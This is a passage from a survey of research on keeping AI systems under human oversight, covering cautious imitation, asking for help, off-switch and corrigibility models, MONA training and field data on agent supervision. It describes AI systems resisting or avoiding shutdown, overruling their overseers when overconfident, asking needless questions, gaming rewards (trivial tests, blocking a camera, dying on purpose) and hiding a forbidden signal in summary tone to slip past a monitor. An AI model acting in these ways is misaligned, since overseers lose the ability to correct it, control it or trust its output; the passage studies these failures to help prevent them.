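In the complaint example, suppose the first hypothesis is true and the representative never offers discounts. An optimiser with the Bayesian average as its reference could offer one every time and incur a penalty of 3.3 nats. With the cautious imitator as the reference, no finite budget would allow this. However, the proposal does not fix the penalty itself, since a budget of 10 nats still lets the system regularly do things that the representative does very rarely.

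The method also needs to let the system decline to act. When the cautious probabilities add up to 0.7, as in the table, a system that always acts must diverge from them by at least $-\ln 0.7$, or 0.36 nats. About 28 such messages would use up a budget of 10 nats, even if the system gained nothing by its choices. If the hypotheses agree on no action at all, the divergence is infinite for every policy that always acts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues therefore let the system refuse, and recommend that it ask a person whenever it does. They also suggest scoring an interrupted run as zero, so that the system has a reason to continue when it can.

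They could not test the idea because the exact imitator requires far too much computation and they considered it an open question how to approximate it. A group of separately trained networks might stand in for the kept hypotheses, as in the robot imitators that hand over control when their networks disagree. They are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. Networks trained on the same records with the same method may well miss some of them.

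Another difficulty is that a language model applying the rule token by token would query too often. Suppose the lowest probabilities that any of several models gives to each possible next token add up to 0.99. The system then has a 1 per cent chance of querying at each token, so it will finish a 500-token email without a query only 0.7 per cent of the time. Many of the disagreements between models would be about wording that the representative does not care about. A usable version would have to compare what whole messages do, such as whether they promise a refund, and that requires some judgement about which differences matter.

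### How many questions safety requires

In the same online discussion, Paul Christiano challenged the number of queries. His hard case has $N$ hypotheses, one of them true, and $N$ decisions. At each decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. The dissenting hypothesis is wrong at every decision but one, where it is the true hypothesis and all the others recommend the same catastrophic action. The learner can't tell in advance which decision that is, so to be safe it has to ask all $N$ times.

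If the hypotheses have equal weights, $N$ is $1/w$. Ordinary Bayesian prediction makes errors in proportion to the logarithm of $1/w$. For a prior weight of one in a million, that logarithm is about 20, but a learner facing Christiano's case would need to ask a million questions. With a prior over all programs, $1/w$ would be enormous.

Cohen accepted the example but thought it would be bizarre for real data to look like that from the start. A single paragraph of someone's writing would contradict at least half of the hypotheses that began with more weight than the truth. While that continues, the truth's weight relative to theirs grows exponentially. He was not convinced that this phase ever ends. If it does, the serious rivals left are treacherous hypotheses, which predict the person correctly until a wrong prediction would do the most damage. The number of questions the imitator asks then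 depends on how much weight these have compared with the truth.

The two disagreed about that ratio. Cohen's best guess was that the truth has the shorter description, because a treacherous hypothesis must compute both what the person would do and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that part of a program can take longer to describe on its own than the whole program, since a short program can generate a longer one and then run it. If the truth took 100 bits more to describe than the treacherous hypotheses, the learner might need to ask about $10^{30}$ questions.

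They also disagreed about timing. Cohen expected many treacherous hypotheses to go wrong at the same few important moments, so that one answer would eliminate many of them. Christiano thought that a competent schemer inside a hypothesis would avoid any moment when a query was almost certain, which would spread the failures out. They did not settle either point.

Another participant sketched a rule that needs fewer questions if designers can limit the bad hypotheses in advance. Let $\delta$ be a known lower limit on the prior weight of the truth and $\varepsilon$ an upper limit on the total prior weight of all malicious hypotheses. The learner acts when the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses behind one action exceeds the weight behind the other by more than $\varepsilon$, since malicious hypotheses could not have made up that difference. It also acts when all of them agree. Otherwise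 it asks. Leaving out constants, the number of questions is about

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

For $\delta$ of one in a million and $\varepsilon$ of one in ten thousand, that is about 113 questions instead of a million. Christiano agreed that this answered his objection for people who always act the same way in the same situation, and expected something like $(\varepsilon/\delta)^2$ for people who act partly at random. He still thought $\varepsilon/\delta$ might be $2^{100}$ or more.

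### Asking without a list of weighted hypotheses

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use a different approach that needs no prior. In their model, each action in each situation has some chance of avoiding catastrophe. The goal is for the product of these chances over $T$ steps to be nearly as high for the agent as for the demonstrator, whom they call a mentor. The agent never observes the chances. When it asks for help, it learns only what the mentor does.

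To learn anything about situations it has not asked about, the agent needs some link between them. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let $m(x)$ be the mentor's action in situation $x$ and $\mu(x, a)$ the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe there. Then for any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

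$$|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|,$$

where $\|x - x'\|$ is the distance between the two and $L$ is a constant. If $L$ is 0.1 and the situations are 0.01 apart, borrowing the mentor's action adds at most one in a thousand to the risk.

The first result holds even with this assumption. If the share of steps on which an agent asks the mentor falls towards zero as runs get longer, its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100 per cent in the worst case, even though the mentor would never cause one.

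The proof uses a hypothetical world with many small risks. Situations are spread evenly along a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a risk of at most one in 20,000. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in the next. An agent that makes a thousand queries in a million steps has no information about at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses wrongly on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 40,000, so the agent's chance of getting through the whole run safely is about one in 77,000.

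The second result is positive but requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The paper gives two versions of this condition. In one, the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that the best possible learner can be forced to make. In the other, no small group of situations is too likely to come up, and the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. The 10,000-section world meets neither version as the number of sections grows.

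The algorithm has two parts. The first keeps a weighted list of policies, asks the mentor at random from time to time, and reduces the weight of policies that would have chosen differently, which keeps the number of wrong proposals low. The second checks each proposed action by looking for a similar stored situation in which the mentor chose that action. If none is close enough, the agent asks. Because of local generalisation, a wrong proposal that passes the check can do only a little harm. Multiplying the few mistakes by the small harm from each gives a total added risk that tends to zero as the planned run length $T$ grows, and so does the share of steps with a query. Designers who plan a longer run can therefore choose a stricter check from the start and still end up with a smaller share of questions, but the result does not imply that the danger fades during a run.

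### Environments with no way back

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may not be much use. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward in environments where some actions have permanent effects. It illustrates the difficulty with two untried actions, one leading to heaven for ever and the other to hell. No agent can find out which is which by experiment.

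Many earlier guarantees avoid this problem by judging an agent only on the situations it gets into. An agent stuck in a permanently bad situation then counts as successful, because nothing it does there makes any difference. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start in the same situation and act separately. It proves that the agent's average shortfall per step and the fraction of steps on which it asks for help both tend to zero, even with infinitely many possible situations and no restarts.

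The algorithm is a version of the one that avoids catastrophe. The new step in the proof is to treat any departure from the path the mentor would have taken as if it were a catastrophe. If the reward per step is between 0 and 1, a departure can reduce the total reward over $T$ steps by at most $T$. The total chance of a harmful departure tends to zero, so the expected loss grows more slowly than $T$.

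The rates are poor when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. With $n$ numbers, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of queries and the average shortfall both shrink as

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}.$$

| Numbers that describe a situation | Share after a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^8$ |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{24}$ |
| 20 | 72% | $10^{84}$ |

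Twenty numbers would be a very crude description of an email. The rate is slow because the agent starts with no knowledge and has to ask questions across the whole space of situations. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and that starting with a set of recordings could improve the rates considerably. The algorithm also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant about its situation, which is not true of an assistant that cannot hear phone calls.

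Local generalisation is the most important assumption. The paper defends it with the example of spots on an X-ray, where spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a good description would have to place the two far apart. Email has many such jumps. "Please send the contract" and "please don't send the contract" differ by one word, but the right action for one may be disastrous for the other. The agent needs only the distance to the nearest earlier case, not the description itself, but the theorem assumes that it measures this distance perfectly. That amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. Without local generalisation, however, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even for easily learned classes of mentor.

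Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, from 2019, is an earlier method for environments where actions can have permanent effects. The agent can delegate any choice to an adviser. As Plaut and colleagues describe it, the agent maintains a Bayesian posterior over finitely many hypotheses about a world with finitely many states, so it could in principle ask about every state. The bound on its lost reward grows in proportion to the number of states.

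In return, the agent can surpass its adviser. If the adviser takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the agent's long-run reward approaches the highest possible. A representative who never does serious harm and writes an excellent reply one time in fifty could in theory train an assistant that writes one every time. The cautious imitator and the agents of Plaut and colleagues are guaranteed only to do about as well as the person they learn from.

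### When the assumptions fail

The cautious imitator can go wrong if the true demonstrator is not on its list. For example, none of the hypotheses allows for the travel agent who asks for a vegetarian restaurant exactly half the time. For this one feature, the imitator behaves well at first. It keeps both one-third and two-thirds, gives each answer the lower of its two probabilities, and asks her the remaining third of the time. But the odds between the two hypotheses still double or halve with each answer, so they drift at random. With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, one hypothesis drops out when one answer leads the other by 47, which takes about 2,200 answers on average. With only one probability left for this feature, the imitator stops asking about it and, because it learns only from answers, keeps the wrong probability indefinitely.

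That error would do little harm, but others could be serious. Suppose the representative never sends a message without approval, but under every hypothesis she does so once in a thousand times. Because the hypotheses agree, the assistant will send unapproved messages without asking. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think it plausible that the imitator would rarely cause a bad event if the best approximation on its list would rarely cause it, but they leave the proof to later work.

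Choosing $\alpha$ is also difficult, because it should be a few orders of magnitude below $w$ and nobody knows $w$ for a real person. If designers lower $\alpha$ in proportion to $w$, halving $w$ multiplies the limit on queries by 16. It helps to have the representative make all the choices at first, because each choice that half of the weight predicted wrongly nearly doubles the weight of the truth. This does not help against hypotheses that agree with the truth throughout that period. Raising $\alpha$ later to reduce annoying questions is also dangerous, because the true hypothesis may then fall out of the set while a treacherous one remains.

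A longer list of hypotheses makes it more plausible that the list includes the true one, as realisability requires, but it also makes the computation less feasible. Restricting the list to programs that run quickly makes the imitator computable in principle, but there are already about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits, and any useful description of a person would be longer than that.

Finally, every guarantee is relative to how well the mentor acts. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better not to build the system. A mentor who is suddenly asked for help must also choose as well as she would have if she had been in charge all along. A representative who joins a correspondence at its fortieth message may not know what the assistant has already promised. The query also has to come early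 enough for the mentor to help. An email can usually wait an hour for an answer, but a driver who gets control of a car one second before a collision will probably still crash.

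## What human oversight adds and where it fails

An assistant that asks for help must first notice that it needs it. If all its hypotheses share an error, it acts without asking, and only someone with other information can correct it. The representative may know from a phone call that a client is about to go bankrupt, or realise that the assistant has been closing complaints just to shorten her list. She can veto a message before it goes out, switch the assistant off, or rate its proposed actions so that it does not pursue distant results on its own judgement. For this to work well, she has to recognise the danger in time, and the assistant must be unable to bypass her decision.

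### Blocking disasters and training a blocker

A typical reinforcement learner avoids a disaster only after it has caused that disaster or a similar one. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a person could prevent even the first one. An overseer watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game for about 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the overseer replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The experimenters then trained a neural network, called the blocker, to imitate these decisions. The blocker took over from the overseer, and the game ran at full speed. They set it to block some harmless actions rather than risk missing a catastrophic one.

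| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes under oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | About 1 in 10,000 frames, against 1 in 200 without oversight |

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents that received the penalty but had no blocker caused far fewer, but never stopped completely. In Pong, this happened because the agent forgot what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30 per cent. The blocker therefore had to stay on permanently. The blocker also worked on other Pong agents, including one that the experimenters had trained to seek out catastrophes.

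Road Runner was harder because the agent gained by dying. If it lost a life at the right moment, it could repeat part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. An early blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen and waited in the corner for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker probably missed this because the position looked unlike its training examples. The experimenters spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data, and the retrained blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. But an optimiser can still exploit rare errors in a learned blocker, as it can in a learned score.

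Labelling also takes a long time when catastrophes are rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

$$\text{time per observation} \times \text{observations per catastrophe} \times \text{catastrophes needed}.$$

In Pong, the human overseer spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations, and the blocker needed 120 examples, so training it took a little over four hours of oversight. If the agent had already learned to avoid most catastrophes and attempted only one in every 100,000 observations, the same training would have taken 110 days. If one in 10,000 of the email assistant's drafts is disastrous and a blocker again needs 120 examples, the representative would have to read drafts for 10,000 hours, at 30 seconds each.

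The experiments included only catastrophes that the overseer could prevent at the last moment. The representative can stop a confidential price list just before it goes out, but if forty slightly careless replies lose a client, there may be no single message that she should have blocked. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a robot-learning system, also lets a learned agent decide when to intervene, but keeps human takeover as a fallback.

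### Why a system might let a person switch it off

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a system would choose to leave its off switch working. Their robot tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, which is worth $U$ to her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let her decide. Let $h(U)$ be the probability that she allows an action worth $U$. The robot's incentive to wait for her is then

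$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[h(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U], 0\}.$$

Suppose the assistant thinks a mass mailing has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the representative and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Sending it now is worth 2 on average. If she knows which case is true and decides correctly, waiting for her decision is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$, so the incentive to wait is 4. At 99 per cent confidence, waiting is still slightly better, at 9.9 against 9.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person decides rationally, the incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

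People make mistakes, though. If the representative makes the wrong decision with probability $e$ in either case, waiting is worth $6 - 10e$, which is less than 2 once $e$ exceeds 0.4. The more confident the assistant is, the lower the error rate at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

| Assistant's confidence that the mailing is good | Error rate above which it stops waiting for her |
|---|---|
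| 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% |

An AI system is sometimes right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. But the same calculation leads an overconfident assistant to overrule a competent adult. Designers cannot solve this by making the assistant as uncertain as possible, because that would make it much less useful. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many situations in which an agent can act or ask. The agent's incentive to accept oversight in this version comes from the rewards it learns, not from uncertainty about what the person wants.

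### When the system's own model is wrong

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's uncertainty about the person is correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when it is not. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.)

In his example, adapted to the email assistant, the assistant chooses between a safe reply worth 1 and a mass mailing worth 2 if it contains nothing confidential and −50 if it does. The two cases are equally likely. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the assistant values a confidential mailing at +54. If so, it prefers the mailing in both cases. The representative's order to stop may convince the assistant that the mailing is confidential, which would strengthen its preference for sending it.

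The error and the confidential mailing occur together 5 per cent of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the expected result. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the representative would do better not to use the assistant. A shutdown order doesn't change this if the assistant can decide whether to obey it.

Carey then supposes the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order. The representative can now ask for the safe reply and shut the assistant down if it starts on the mailing instead. She gets 1 when the assistant works properly and 0 when it does not, for an average of 0.9. But the loss returns if the faulty assistant can find a way around the point where she can stop it. Rewarding the assistant for accepting shutdown can make it shut itself down needlessly. A reward exactly equal to what it would lose by stopping works only if avoiding the shutdown button leaves it worse off.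 Even a tiny gain from avoiding the button is enough to make it do so.

A wrong model of the human can cause the same failure. Suppose the representative always decides correctly, but the assistant assumes that she errs 10 per cent of the time. If the assistant is 95 per cent confident that the mailing should go out, it will send it without waiting for her.

The example shows that the off-switch theorem offers least protection when the model is wrong, which is when people most need the switch. It does not show how often such failures would happen, because Carey's 10 per cent is an assumption and testing would probably catch a reversed sign. Carey recommends that shutdown depend on a small module that engineers can verify, not on everything the system believes being correct. For the email assistant, this could be a mail server that sends nothing without the representative's click. Losing an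 instruction, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox, could not disable such a rule, though an assistant with access to a second mail account could still get around it.

### A system with nothing left to learn from people

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about her values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. MIRI turned this into a general objection to the approach of Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, arguing that a system that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to defer to them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute over this problem, which is called fully updated deference.

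In the mailing example, suppose the representative errs 5 per cent of the time, so waiting for her is worth 5.5. If the assistant could instead read a month of her correspondence and become certain whether the mailing is good, its decision would be worth 6, so it would prefer to do that, provided nobody switched it off first. A system that expects to learn this much in the future therefore has a reason to resist shutdown now.

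Resisting shutdown would do little harm if the system had learned its overseer's true values, because it would then do what she wanted. But if it still mistakes her habits for preferences, it will treat her attempt to switch it off as one of her mistakes. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI would be open to learning more about which colour people prefer, but it is already certain that it should make paperclips.

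Leaving the system permanently uncertain does not solve the problem. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a learner may be unable to tell which of two goals a person has even when she chooses her action perfectly, because the same action may be best for both. But if her decision tells the system nothing about the remaining uncertainty, then $h(U)$ is the same for every $U$, and waiting for her is never better than choosing the best option now. The system has a reason to defer only if she can resolve some of its uncertainty and it has no other way to do so equally well.

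The email assistant is in that position whenever the representative knows something from a phone call that the assistant has not heard. The objection is strongest against a very capable system that can observe almost everything about people and chooses whatever it expects to be most valuable. The objection does not establish how capable a real system would have to be before it no longer had a reason to defer.

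### Judging actions instead of outcomes

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed the approval-directed agent, which chooses actions by their expected approval instead of pursuing outcomes directly. It estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer needs to understand the choice at hand, but she does not have to define a good future in advance.

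Christiano expects mistakes in such a design to be milder. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent behaves carelessly, but it does not pursue a wrong goal or try to stop her from correcting it. However, the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both it and the overseer, so it misses good actions whose value she cannot see.

Whether the assistant holds back depends on how the representative rates actions. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that a promise to a client is safe and thinks she knows whether it is. If she rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, the promise has an expected rating of 0.99, against 0.01 for holding back, so the assistant sends it. If she rates holding back 0.999 even when the promise is safe, because the delay does so little harm, the assistant holds back.

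In a comment on Arbital, a website that explains topics such as AI safety, Christiano reports an objection from Yudkowsky. An agent that predicts people's approval might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises some notion of utility, and then act on that notion even where it leads to disaster. A strong search could also find an action whose description misleads the overseer. This danger is greater if she approves whole plans, because a long plan gives the search many more ways to influence her.

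### Training an agent to look only one step ahead

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar idea into a training method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, whereas MONA rewards it only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The host of the podcast AXRP (2025) explains that tampering with a reward means giving something up now for a later gain, so training does not encourage it if each step has to be worthwhile when the agent takes it.

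In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how thorough they were. Suppose, for illustration, that easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9, and that the program then passes all the easy tests but only 60 per cent of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, which favours easy tests by 1.9 to 1.5. MONA leaves out the program's later reward when scoring the tests, so both kinds score 0.9 and the model gains nothing by writing easy ones.

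With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its results.

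The third experiment was a grid game in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. It could score twice by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the released results that an ordinary agent did this 91.5 per cent of the time, while a MONA agent never did and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

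These experiments show that MONA can work in small settings built to reward cheating. It depends on the overseer predicting whether an action will help, without observing its results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the hidden signals returned because the copy responded to them. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering the user or writing a program that simply contains the expected test answers.

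MONA limits how well a system can perform. Farquhar and colleagues say that it would be difficult, if not impossible, for MONA to produce a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, a winning move in Go that initially looked like a mistake to experts. They do not recommend MONA for present systems and suggest monitoring for cheating first. They think MONA may become necessary when developers cannot tolerate even a few disguised failures.

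Imperfect approval may reduce performance more than ideal approval does. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the grid game with a learned one. In the best version, the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so short training may explain much of the drop.

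### How people supervise agents in practice

The best available field data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed use of the company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, its programming agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for everything in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

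Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the interruptions do not show how many mistakes users missed. Users often stepped in to supply technical context or because the agent was slow, not to prevent harm.

On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while only 11 per cent of stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

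People supervised complex work less closely. When agents acted through Anthropic's service for other developers, 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, against 67 per cent on highly complex tasks. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in Anthropic's sample of nearly a million. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. These figures depend on Claude's own classifications and cover only one company's models.

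Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that people approve 93 per cent of agents' requests. This rate alone does not show whether they pay attention. If 7 per cent of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 93 per cent, but so would someone who rejected 7 per cent at random and let nearly all the harmful ones through. Companies could learn more by slipping in requests they know to be bad and counting how many of these the reviewers catch.

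The programmer Simon Willison wrote in August 2026 that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make an agent safe. He prefers Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces constant manual approval, but says it would not have prevented the action in 11 per cent of the cases under discussion. Automated approval therefore has much the same weakness as the Road Runner blocker.

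Suppose the representative reviews 100 drafts a day and one in a thousand is harmful. Over 250 working days she sees 25 harmful drafts. If she catches 90 per cent, two or three get through, but if she is tired and catches only half, 12 or 13 do. Speed makes the problem much worse. Ten thousand copies of her assistant, each working at 50 times her pace, would write 50 million messages a day, and spending a minute on each would take about 100,000 full-time reviewers.

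### Harms that a reviewer cannot see

More time does not help a reviewer who cannot see the harm. In the loan experiment, the monitor saw everything the model wrote and imposed almost no penalties. In one pair of applications identical except for nationality, the summary for the Welsh applicant described her debts as very low compared with her income, while the summary for the English applicant stressed how little money she had left. Each summary would look reasonable to someone who had not seen the other. Farquhar and colleagues exposed the bias by changing only the nationality and comparing the results, which an overseer would do only if she suspected that nationality mattered.

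Training the system on human approval can make the errors that reviewers miss more common. If the representative who reviews its drafts catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones, training on her decisions discourages drafts like those and rewards drafts like the 10 per cent she misses. A second reviewer helps only by catching some of the harmful drafts that she misses.

Arbital's *In defense of maximization* suggests that overseers use other AI systems of similar ability to find objections to a proposed action or argue for an alternative. These systems could find problems that a person would miss, provided they do not share the first system's errors and have a reason to report what they find. Farquhar and colleagues describe how such help can fail if an overseer relies on a prediction market to judge the loan summaries. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly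 predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning why the traders expected it to do well.
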